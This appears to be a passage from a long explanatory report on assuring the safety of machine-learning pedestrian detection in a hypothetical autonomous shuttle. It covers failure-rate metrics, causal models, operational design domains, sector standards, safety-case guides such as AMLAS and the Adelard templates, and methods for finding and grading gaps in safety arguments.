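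The ISCaP template breaks down the probability of a crash into how often a scenario occurs, how often an error pattern occurs in it, and how often a crash follows. It then splits the error rate by conditions that affect only perception. The shuttle's engineers would get measures such as how often the detector loses a person in the shuttle's path throughout the last 25 m in low sun. Such measures are much more closely related to harm than recall is, but the template works only if the engineers have found every hazardous pattern. It also relies on the rest of the vehicle working as designed.

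Averages can hide severe failures. *When and How Severely* (2026), a paper on AI driving models, argues that disturbances such as sensor noise can cause the same average error in a vehicle's path but carry different risks, because some lead to mostly minor failures and others to mostly severe ones. The paper also argues that a single noise limit for all driving scenarios was too strict for four of the six it examined.

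Precision depends heavily on the share of test frames that contain a person. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds a person in 99% of the frames that contain one and reports a false one in 1 of every 1,000 empty frames. If half of the test frames contain a person, its precision is 99.9%. On a street where only 1 frame in 1,000 contains a person, about half of its reports are false. A robustness score measures how well the detector handles small changes to particular images, but not how often such changes occur on the street.

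Even with the right measure, the result depends on the mix of situations, which nobody knows exactly. A detector that misses 1 person in 200 in low sun and 1 in 100,000 otherwise meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 only if low sun accounts for less than about 1.8% of encounters. A few cloudy weeks during the count could lower the measured share of low-sun encounters enough to change whether the detector appears to meet the limit.

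Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a detector that meets a pass mark in one condition still meets it in another. They noted that ISO 21448's statistical example assumes a single environment and does not cover others. Their detector finds cars in LiDAR data (laser distance measurements). They set an uncertainty threshold for rejecting detections, to keep wrong detections below a chosen share of those accepted. They then used the same threshold at greater distances and in rain.

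When they treated each frame as independent, they found that some thresholds no longer met the limit after such changes. When they instead counted whole recordings, which is necessary because frames are similar to each other, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that any target was met. AUROC, a common measure of how well uncertainty scores separate correct detections from wrong ones, did not fall in rain, so an engineer who relied on it would have missed the threshold failures.

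Some thresholds stayed within the limit, but only by also rejecting most of the correct detections. The detector could pass the test while failing to report most of the cars to the software that plans the vehicle's path. If the shuttle's requirements limited false reports but not misses, an equally dangerous detector could meet them.

### Burton's causal model and its evidence

A failure rate does little to help the engineers improve the detector or predict how it will behave elsewhere. Burton therefore adapts a model from dependability engineering that traces a failure back to its causes. For the man pushing the rack of clothes, the cause might be a shortage of training images of partly hidden people. The resulting insufficiency is the network's poor generalisation to such people. The man in low sun is the triggering condition, and the detector's report of an empty road is the error. The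 error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it and the shuttle can drive on.

Burton groups the evidence for a safety case into four categories.

| Category | What engineers examine | Example from the shuttle | What a critic could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | The failure rate on a sample of inputs | Misses in 50,000 staged encounters | Does the sample match the street? |
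| Insufficiencies in the model | How errors are distributed, what triggers them, how robust the model is and how it reaches its outputs | The length of runs of missed frames in low sun | Does this property affect injuries? |
| Operation-time measures | The share of errors that other safeguards catch | A radar check for people the camera misses | Can both fail together? |
| Design-time measures | The choice of data, network and operating conditions | More training images of partly hidden people | Do new tests show an improvement? |

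He combines the first three categories in a formula. For each relevant property k of the model:

E_k ≥ VT_k and OT_k ≥ DC_k, for all k ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

E_k is the measured result for the property and VT_k its validation target. OT_k is the share of the corresponding errors that safeguards catch in operation, and DC_k is the share they need to catch. On the right, λ is the failure rate and AC the minimum success rate from the safety contract. The arrow stands for an inductive inference, so the conclusion could be false even if every test on the left succeeds. Burton wants engineers to choose evidence that makes this "leap of faith" as small as possible.

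The formula lets engineers trade one kind of evidence against another. If radar catches 9 in 10 of the people the camera misses, the detector's looser pass mark can relax from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. But the engineers must measure radar's detection rate on the people the camera misses. If radar detects 90% of all pedestrians but only half of those the camera misses, the pass mark is 1 in 5,000. Betschinske and colleagues likewise warn against relying on redundancy where two channels share a weakness.

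Some errors are also easier to catch than others. A plausibility check can discard a "person" who appears for a single frame, but when the detector misses someone, there is no report to check. Burton therefore suggests that engineers may do better to tune a model to miss fewer people and accept some scattered false reports. The shuttle's engineers could do the same, as long as their filter kept needless hard stops below one per 20,000 km.

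If the evidence is still unconvincing, the engineers change the design and repeat the cycle. Burton expects that for many applications they will also have to restrict where the system operates or accept that it is available less often.

The causal model shows which evidence is relevant, but it doesn't give values for VT_k and DC_k. To set a limit on runs of missed frames, the engineers need experiments on the particular system to find out how strongly such runs affect the failure rate. Burton attributes the slow progress to a split between safety researchers, who have described how to structure arguments but haven't given detailed criteria for the evidence, and machine-learning researchers, who have improved individual metrics but haven't shown how they affect overall safety. A 2023 presentation of *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* still listed target values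 for common machine-learning metrics as an open research question.

### Formal descriptions of the operational design domain

The engineers can test the detector in low sun only if low sun is on their list of conditions. Several research groups therefore want to describe the operational design domain in a form that a computer can check, so engineers are less likely to leave something out. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) judges such descriptions by criteria from ISO 26262, including completeness, internal consistency and whether engineers can trace each requirement to its source. If the shuttle's domain were described this way, a program could detect that the shuttle is allowed to run in light rain but no test case includes rain.

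Engineers usually list the operating conditions themselves. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving these conditions mathematically from data alone, for uses such as aviation. This avoids relying on anyone's memory or imagination, but data recorded only in summer would not show winter conditions.

A list also leaves out how conditions affect one another. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose using causal models to turn expert knowledge into requirements for data and models. Suppose December brings both low sun and crowds of shoppers to the loop. If every training image with low sun also shows a crowd, the network may learn to rely on the crowd and miss a person walking alone. A causal diagram would have arrows from the month to both the sun and the crowds,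 so the engineers could see that they need images of nearly empty streets in low sun.

In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a machine-checkable model of the surroundings, the context and the system's own state that defines when the system can operate safely. The model combines fixed rules, probabilities and causal links. They intend it to help close the semantic gap by letting engineers trace hazards to their causes and derive requirements from them.

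The approach builds on structural causal models, in which an equation calculates each variable from its direct causes, usually with a random term for omitted influences. For the shuttle, sun angle and wet paving might determine glare, and glare might determine how far away the detector finds people. Speed determines the stopping distance. If glare cuts the detection distance to 12 m and the shuttle takes half a second to react, it can stop in time only below about 23 km/h. This gives the engineers a requirement to slow down in glare and a record of the reasons for it.

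*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues for causal models because predicting what will probably happen differs from working out what would happen if somebody changed the conditions. Suppose the shuttle's records show few near-misses in low sun because staff slowed it down on those afternoons. A model that learned only correlations might rate low sun as harmless, and an operator who then removed the speed limit would make the shuttle dangerous in low sun. A causal model that includes the speed limit could predict this.

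Such a model still depends on what its developers include. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns that well-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for missing variables, omitted relationships or a wrong causal structure. If nobody thought of racks of clothes, the model might give an accurate risk estimate for ordinary pedestrians but no estimate for the man behind the rack. A computer can check that every condition in the model has a matching requirement, but not that the model contains every condition on the street.

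The figures also need evidence. The 12 m detection distance has to come from tests, and a causal diagram does not make those tests more representative. The conditions that people name do not fully determine what a neural network will do, either. A formal model of the street would probably describe the two video frames in Burton and colleagues' example in the same way, yet the network's outputs for them differed sharply.

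The presentation of *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls a related problem the "specification paradox". Engineers use machine learning because they cannot fully specify a task, but they must still specify the conditions in which the result is safe. Causal models reduce the problem where experts understand the causes, as with glare and stopping distance, but help much less with defining what makes a shape recognisable as a person.

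*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* therefore treats safety conclusions as conditional on the model's assumptions and recommends checking those assumptions while the system runs. A separate safety filter would then accept, change or reject each proposed action. The shuttle could measure glare and slow down when the glare exceeded the tested range, but it would not check for delivery robots unless somebody had thought to include them.

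## Arguing safety where standards and good practice are immature

Once the shuttle's engineers have a pass mark for the detector, they must convince an assessor that they have done enough to meet it. For the brake controller, they can do this largely by showing that they followed an established standard. No standard for learned components has a comparable record, so they have to justify far more of their work on the detector themselves.

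### What an accepted method replaces

Under IEC 61508, engineers first rate the risk posed by a function's failure. Tables convert the rating into a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and further tables list measures for each stage of software development at that level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that engineers keep some freedom, because different combinations of measures can satisfy the same level.

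Suppose the brake controller is assigned SIL 2. Its engineers choose design rules, reviews and tests from the tables and record their work. They do not have to show how many errors the reviews removed. The assessor accepts the measures because engineers have used them for decades on similar software.

Engineers also rely on good practice in ALARP decisions, including to decide when they can stop reducing risk. Without it they depend more on weighing costs against benefits, and for a learned component they seldom know the benefit. Suppose a company offers to check the labels on the shuttle's training images for £5,000. At the human rate, the shuttle would cause about £8,600 of harm over ten years. With a disproportion factor of 10, the city must pay for the check if it would prevent more than about 6% of that harm, but nobody can say in advance whether better labels would prevent 1% or 30%.

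Adler and Klaes note that an auditor can check every document a standard requires, but the reason those documents demonstrate safety stays implicit. This becomes a problem when a system doesn't fit the assumptions of the committee that wrote the standard. One such assumption is that safety functions are fairly simple, which is true of a light barrier that shuts down a machine but not of a detector that has to interpret a crowded street.

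### Why machine builders cannot just add a table

Adler and Klaes examined the problem for industrial machinery in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, and discussed it at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. The European Machinery Directive required that a software fault not lead to a hazardous situation, but its supporting standards covered only conventionally programmed software. A manufacturer could therefore hardly show compliance for a mobile robot whose safety depended on a neural network, and the robot might stay off the market even if it would have made a warehouse safer.

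Machine builders traditionally reduce risk in a fixed order. They first remove hazards by design, for example by fitting a weaker motor. Then they add protective devices such as light barriers, and finally they warn users about the remaining risk. A robot arm that always moves slowly is safer beside a worker but gets less done. Slowing the arm only when somebody is near allows more work, but the arm then has to detect people. In an open yard, a robot that swerves around people may also meet cyclists, and its evasive manoeuvre could be wrong for them if no engineer considered them.

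Adler and Klaes argue that the obvious remedy, writing new tables of measures for training data and network design at each SIL, would be difficult. The new measures should be as effective as the old ones at the same level, but the standards never state how effective the old ones are. The standards do give failure probabilities for each level, but engineers apply these only to random hardware faults and treat all software faults as systematic.

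The levels would also be too strict. A SIL 4 function may fail on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The shuttle's two pass marks happen to match the two ends of the SIL 4 range, although IEC 61508 would rate a function used 500 times a year by its failures per hour, not per demand.

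The comparison is somewhat unfair to machine learning, because the error rates date from 2022 and one misread image rarely means a missed pedestrian. But engineers who want to claim that a detector with a 1% error rate per image misses only 1 person in 10,000 have to justify the lower figure themselves, with no table to look it up in.

Adler and Klaes therefore propose a general argument that developers can adapt. Developers would first show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, and that other parts of the system limit the consequences when the model is wrong. They would then argue for both a numerical target and ALARP, as with the warehouse robot. Writing the argument out also exposes assumptions. If a robot uses an infrared camera to detect workers, for instance, its safety depends on body heat showing through their clothes, and the factory may have to restrict what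 they wear.

### Targets in other sectors

Other sectors also have a safety target for the whole system, or a rule for setting one, but they lack a settled way to derive a target for a learned component from it.

| Sector | Target for the whole system | What regulators accept for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | At most about one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours | Guidance and draft EU rules, so far mainly for AI that assists people or works with them | Final rules and a finished industry standard |
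| Rail (EU) | At most one failure per billion operating hours, where it could directly cause a catastrophic accident | The same three routes as for any other technology | A recognised code or proven comparison system for learned functions |
| Nuclear (Britain) | A yearly risk of death for people off the site below 1 in 10,000, with 1 in a million as the aim | AI whose failure other safeguards can contain | A trusted way to estimate how often a learned component fails |
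| Medical devices | Criteria that the manufacturer sets | Devices with enough clinical or comparative evidence | A common criterion and a method for deriving model requirements from it |
| Machinery | Risk reduction in a fixed order, with a SIL for each safety function | Mostly AI on which safety does not depend | Measures of known effectiveness for learned safety functions |

In aviation, testing alone cannot show that the target is met. For 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight, without a catastrophic failure. They calculate the failure rate of hardware from the failure rates of its parts, but they don't assign a failure rate to software. Instead, they meet the objectives listed in DO-178C, with 71 for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level that has any.

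Many of these objectives concern traceability, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. A network that has learned to find a runway in fog lacks traceability, as does the shuttle's detector. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility among the tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, so machine learning is most in demand for tasks that don't suit the old method.

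In November 2025, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposed AI rules, which contain general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them that autumn, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the rules. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA has also overseen a two-year research project to find concrete ways of demonstrating "learning assurance", its term for confidence in how developers prepare data and train a model (EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the results). In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

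European **rail** law shows most clearly how good practice can replace argument. For each hazard, a company may follow a recognised code of practice, compare its system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The first two routes rely on other people's experience. A tram with a learned obstacle detector has no long-established code to follow and few proven systems to copy, so its engineers are mostly left with the third route, where they must meet the limit of one failure per billion hours. Rail engineers normally support such figures for software by following development standards, but those standards were written for conventional programming, and learned software has no established equivalent.

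Several nuclear regulators, mostly European, advise extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system, even a conventional one, fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The looser pass mark for the shuttle's detector is at that limit. In 2024 the Canadian, British and US regulators jointly advised developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how autonomous the AI is. For example, a power station might let a neural network recommend maintenance while a conventional system remains responsible for shutting down the reactor. The neural network then doesn't need a very low failure rate, but this approach works only where a conventional system can do the critical job.

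Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, which requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not say what level is acceptable. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through a comparison with a device already on sale. This resembles the "at least as good" principle and lets a regulator decide without a general theory of how to assure machine learning. Such a comparison helps less with a system such as AI Clinician, which has no close predecessor. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers preparing a safety argument for that system found it hardest to define the scope and the safety requirements. Doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model might lead to them.

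### The standards in late 2026

Standards bodies have been trying to fill these gaps for several years. Their work on road vehicles is the most advanced, although much of it is provisional.

| Document | Subject | Status | What developers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 | Pass marks and whether the evidence is enough |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of automated driving systems | Published in 2025 | The acceptance criterion for a particular vehicle |
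| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Published in 2024 as a technical report | Which measures are sufficient |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment | Draft, with publication planned for the end of 2026 | Whether regulators will accept the finished method |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the EU AI Act | Published in 2026 | How safe the product must be |
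| prEN 18228 | Risk management under the EU AI Act | Draft | The acceptable level of risk |

ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) with less agreement than a full standard needs, but must withdraw or replace it after six years at most. ISO/PAS 8800 helps engineers derive evidence for a safety argument about a vehicle's AI. The shuttle's engineers could use it to decide what to investigate, but it does not give a tolerable miss rate.

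ISO and IEC wrote TR 5469 to connect AI with functional safety. A technical report is only informative, so they also began work on a specification, TS 22440, that would contain requirements. In 2022 Adler and Klaes thought that the report was moving towards a rule-based approach. If so, the committee still faces the problem they raised of how to check that its rules for AI are as effective as the older rules for software.

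The aviation standard has taken longer. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on the subject since 2019, starting with a list of the gaps in existing certification methods. EUROCAE invited public comments on the draft in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)). Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month give June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed the standard as under development that June. EUROCAE's working group page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

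The EU AI Act depends heavily on standards. If a provider of a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published, regulators presume the system meets the legal requirements it covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop such standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August.

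The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules themselves. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or border control, now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The committee responsible had 35 standards under development and 18 published, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, but by October 2026 only one of them was a harmonised standard for the Act.

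Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports the publication of that standard, EN 18286. The standard covers quality management, and a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with only Article 17 of the Act. A company could organise and check its work well and still build a detector that misses too many people.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, addresses undefined safety targets more directly. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. But, like ISO 14971, it "does not specify acceptable risk levels" (StandICT.eu, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*). The German consultation on the draft ended on 11 November 2026, according to Germany's standards body (DIN, 2026). Once the standard is final, providers will have to define a target, but they will still choose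 it themselves.

The Act also applies differently across sectors. It covers medical devices directly, while vehicles, aircraft and trains come mainly under their own laws, to which legislators are to add the AI requirements (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*). Since the 2026 amendments, machinery with AI need only comply with machinery law, provided that people get equivalent protection (Mondaq's *EU AI Act*). The shuttle's engineers therefore cannot expect the Act's standards to settle their safety argument, even once they are all ready.

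### What developers use meanwhile

Without settled standards, developers have turned to guides for writing a safety argument. TIGARS, a British and Japanese study of autonomous road vehicles, took this approach before most of the new standards existed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that engineers could not rely on standards for machine-learning components. They outlined a safety case for an experimental vehicle and used it to see which claims lacked support. They had little trouble structuring the case but more trouble finding evidence for it, because testing and verification methods were too immature to support claims about how learned components behave.

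The best-known guide is AMLAS, from the University of York, which Paterson and colleagues developed because there was "no established practice" for machine-learning safety. It has six stages, each with a partly completed argument for developers to fill in. For the shuttle's detector, the engineers would:

1. define the detector's part in each hazard, such as failing to report a person in the shuttle's path
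2. turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a limit on runs of missed frames
3. justify the data, including the number of images with low sun and wheelchair users
4. justify how they designed and trained the network
5. verify the model on data they kept separate from training
6. show that it still works on the shuttle's own computer and in service

The stages overlap, and the engineers may return to an earlier one after a failure. If the detector performs badly in fog at stage five, they may have to collect more foggy images at stage three. Stage six matters because the computer in a vehicle often stores a network's parameters less precisely than the machine that trained it. A detector that passed every earlier test could fail after the transfer, so the engineers repeat the tests on the final hardware.

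Researchers have applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, a wildfire alarm, and a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. The wildfire alarm's two main hazards were missing a real fire and reporting a false one. During deployment of the cancer system, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified in the design stages. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the diseased tissue, an error that an evaluation counting only correct diagnoses would have missed.

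These cases suggest that engineers can use the method in quite different fields, but they do not show that products built with it cause less harm. An older standard is persuasive because it has that kind of record. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how to define precise metrics for model requirements, and how to justify on safety grounds the qualities they require of the data. An article for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, adds that AMLAS does not define "sufficiently safe". The shuttle's engineers could therefore complete all six stages and still need a safety target from the council.

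AMLAS also covers only the learned component, so developers have to combine it with guidance for the whole system. York's companion method, SACE, starts from the setting in which an autonomous system operates and includes what happens when the system leaves it. For the shuttle, SACE would cover the choice of route and the response to unexpected fog, while AMLAS would cover the detector.

The US standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole product and lists topics the case must address, but sets no pass marks. It also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim or assumption holds in service. For example, an indicator could show that the shuttle had begun to encounter pedestrians more often than the pass mark assumes, even if nobody had been hurt.

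SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V3* (2022), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, leaves more open to interpretation. It applies to many industries, so its objectives sometimes use words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and developers must explain and justify how they interpret them. This is more honest than setting a precise rule without evidence. But two developers could defend quite different readings of "suitable training data", and an assessor would have no common standard for choosing between them.

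The Adelard templates deal most directly with unsettled good practice. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote them at Adelard, a safety consultancy, for Britain's defence research laboratory. They argue that a system is acceptably safe if its requirements capture all the necessary safe behaviour and the system meets them at launch and later. Showing that the requirements are complete includes listing the relevant laws and standards, recording where the system complies, and justifying where it does not.

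Bloomfield and colleagues found that the few standards available for autonomous systems were mostly unproven in practice. Developers could follow all of them and still doubt whether they had covered good practice. The templates treat this doubt as a defeater and suggest that developers use the good practice that exists, even if it is not well established, and justify any departure from it. They also suggest analysing the risks thoroughly and beginning with a limited deployment to gain confidence.

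This advice requires developers to explain why they depart from a guide. Suppose a new guide recommends at least 5,000 images for each lighting condition. The shuttle's engineers have only 2,000 with low sun, but staged tests show that the detector performs no better when they train it on more. They could depart from the guide and cite those results. If they had stopped at 2,000 because they ran out of money, they would have no such justification, and the safety case would show it. The recommendation is useful even if 5,000 is the wrong number, because it gives the assessor a place to start asking questions.

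A limited deployment helps only if it can reveal a problem. A year without an accident would be weak evidence about the shuttle's injury rate, so the engineers would need to count instances of late braking or have an attendant record every person the detector missed. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that the first users may face a period of increased risk, which developers must show is acceptable.

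### The case against bespoke arguments

Critics of these guides can object that developers, who want their product approved, choose their own claims and evidence. An engineer who must fill a gap in an argument can usually find a reason why the gap does not matter. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt about a safety case. They also observe that an assessor who doubts a review panel's competence should doubt its list of weaknesses too.

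In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm this. The aircraft was conventional and well understood, so the same mistake should be even easier to make with a neural network that performs impressively in demonstrations.

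Independent assessors can catch some of this, but they need criteria to assess against. Participants in the ExamAI discussions worried that different auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case. One British framework sets out how to conduct an assessment, but not the conditions for accepting the argument. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to judge such arguments. Suppliers may also want to keep parts of their argument confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws. Using a checklist is faster and cheaper than assessing a safety argument, and a checklist is harder to manipulate.

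The usual objection to writing a checklist too early is that it can make a weak method compulsory. Around 2020, for example, researchers were developing ways to prove "pointwise robustness", meaning that small changes to a particular input do not change a network's output. The TIGARS notes and the Adelard templates found that such proofs gave little evidence about the safety of an autonomous vehicle. If a standard had required them, developers would have spent money on the proofs and assessors might have accepted them as evidence. A company that had paid for the tools would then have had a reason to oppose removing the requirement.

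Pressure to finish the AI Act's standards makes this a practical concern. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) said they could skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well, and deal with comments from that consultation in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. But an expert could point out a weakness in a draft, and the draft could still be published unchanged and carry a legal presumption of conformity.

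Self-interest can shape standards too. Sitting on a committee takes time and money, which Adler and Klaes note large organisations can spare more easily than small ones. A company that cannot write its own safety argument may still help write the rules for everyone's safety arguments. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Developers' bias is at least easier to find in a published safety case than in the minutes of a closed committee.

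The objection is strongest where developers choose the target as well as the method, especially if they do so after seeing the test results. The reply applies best to technical details, such as network design or the number of training images, because today's best method may soon look poor. Regulators can therefore treat targets and technical details differently. The KAN article recommends that they focus on the essential claims near the top of a safety case, because detailed requirements lower down may not belong in every valid argument.

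For the shuttle, the council could set the injury target, specify which groups of people the engineers must consider separately, and give the assessor the right to see the data, while leaving the engineers to choose how to train the detector. Two assessors might still disagree, but they would be judging the same claims. If the council published their disagreements, they would be useful to the people who write the next standard.

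Developing good practice also requires evidence. Adler and Klaes recommend trial areas where developers can use safety cases on real systems, with public funding for those who do the early work without profiting directly. They found many such projects with automated shuttle buses but few in manufacturing. A city that publishes its shuttle's safety case, including the parts that proved wrong, would help other cities avoid some of the same mistakes.

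## Finding the gaps in a safety argument

An assessor will find something written under almost every claim in the shuttle's safety case, so they need a way to search for weak points that doesn't depend on how well the engineers have presented the strong ones.

### Separating safety from confidence

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed splitting the safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument covers only how the engineers control each hazard, for example "the controller stops the shuttle within 14.5 m". The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument, for example "the testers followed the test procedure". Authors who mix the two tend to include anything that might bear on safety, which makes weak points easy to overlook.

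A reviewer can use the method as follows:

1. **Mark each link in the diagram.** A line from a claim to its sub-claims asserts that the sub-claims are enough (an asserted inference). A line to a definition, list or assumption asserts that it suits this argument (asserted context). A line to a piece of evidence asserts that the evidence supports the claim (an asserted solution). The reviewer draws a small black rectangle on each line.
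2. **Collect the reasons for believing each assertion.** For evidence and context, the reviewer checks both that the material is free from flaws and that it fits this use.
3. **List what nobody knows about the assertion.** Hawkins and colleagues call each such gap in knowledge an assurance deficit.
4. **Ask whether each deficit matters.** The reviewer can accept it if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the argument would hold up anyway.
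5. **Deal with the deficits that matter.** The engineers can change the design, restrict how the system operates, add an independent line of argument or gather more evidence.

The reviewer of the brake test report in the shuttle's diagram notices that the testers may have used an older version of the software and that they tested only on dry paving. Checking the test log settles the doubt about the version. The doubt about the paving is more serious, because the shuttle may run in light rain and wet surfaces lengthen stopping distances. Contrary evidence therefore probably exists, and nothing else on board would stop the vehicle. The engineers have to repeat the tests in the wet or keep the shuttle in the depot when it rains.

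Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary insulin pump. One deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They accept it because nobody has reported such faults and tests of the pump would reveal a discrepancy. Another doubt arises because the argument divides all doses into "commanded" ones, which the patient requests, and "uncommanded" ones. Some pumps take instructions over Bluetooth, and the definition may not make clear which group a dose ordered by an attacker belongs to.

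A large safety case may have too many links to write a full confidence argument for each, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest starting with those that matter most for reducing risk. They also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. For example, if the shuttle's engineers tested both the cameras and the radar only in summer, the two sets of results would support each other less than they seem to.

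Reviewers may also disagree about what a link means. Graydon points out in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that definitions of the context element in Goal Structuring Notation allow several interpretations. One reader may take the box describing the shuttle's operational design domain as a limit on the claim, while another takes it as background information. They could then trust the same diagram to different degrees.

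### Grading the doubts

A careful reviewer of the detector will find many deficits. Burton and Herd sort them with two scales. The first comes from the economist Sheila Dow, and they use its first four levels.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | Whether the next pedestrian happens to look up |
| 2 | How likely the claim is, given the evidence | The range of miss rates that fits 50,000 encounters |
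| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether staged encounters resemble real ones |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands what produces the results | Whether the detector has weaknesses nobody has thought of |

The second scale is severity, or how hard it is to make a judgement. Uncertainty is mild when engineers know enough to state a reliable probability, severe when they can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and ignorance when they can make none. An argument deserves high confidence only if its uncertainty is mild at all four levels.

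This helps engineers avoid gathering the wrong evidence. Staging another 50,000 encounters without a miss would lower the upper bound on the miss rate from 6 to 3 in 100,000, which reduces the uncertainty at level 2. But if they stage them all in July, they learn nothing new about low winter sun, and the doubts at levels 3 and 4 remain.

Burton and Herd apply the scales to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Several of their doubts concern out-of-distribution detection, a software safeguard that flags inputs unlike those the network learned from.

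| Claim | Type of assertion | Doubt | Grade | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers have defined the possible inputs well enough | Solution | Nobody fully understands what counts as a pedestrian | Severe, possibly ignorance (level 4) | Detect all obstacles, restrict the surroundings, keep collecting observations |
| The safety requirements are complete and consistent | Inference | The chosen properties may not reflect the weaknesses that cause danger | Level 3 | Systematic safety analysis based on measured performance |
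| Safeguards deal with the remaining errors | Context | It is hard to define an unfamiliar input | As in the first row, and the network is hard to interpret | As in the first row |
| Safeguards deal with the remaining errors | Solution | It is hard to measure how well the safeguard works | Levels 3 and 4 | Dedicated tests, including artificial and altered images |
| Safeguards deal with the remaining errors | Inference | Unfamiliar inputs may not be what causes the failures | Severe | Safety analysis, with experiments on how often such inputs occur and cause errors |

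The shuttle's safeguard should flag the man with the rack of clothes as unfamiliar. To measure how often it flags unfamiliar scenes, the engineers need a collection of them, but they can stage only the ones they think of. They also can't define "unfamiliar" until they have defined "ordinary", so the doubts about the safeguard depend partly on the doubt in the first row. "Detect all obstacles" is an attractive fix because it reduces the need for either definition.

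The table is an illustration rather than an experiment, and two reviewers might grade the same doubt differently. Burton and Herd expect engineers to repeat the exercise. If they cannot resolve a doubt, they may have to renegotiate the detector's requirements with whoever designs the rest of the vehicle. New observations after launch may justify looser restrictions, or may undermine an assumption and force the operator to withdraw the vehicle.

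### Arguing by elimination

Hawkins and colleagues' reviewer starts with what the engineers assert, whereas in eliminative argumentation the engineers start with reasons why they might be wrong, called defeaters. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, uses this principle to assess how much confidence a safety case deserves. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", which grows as engineers eliminate defeaters.

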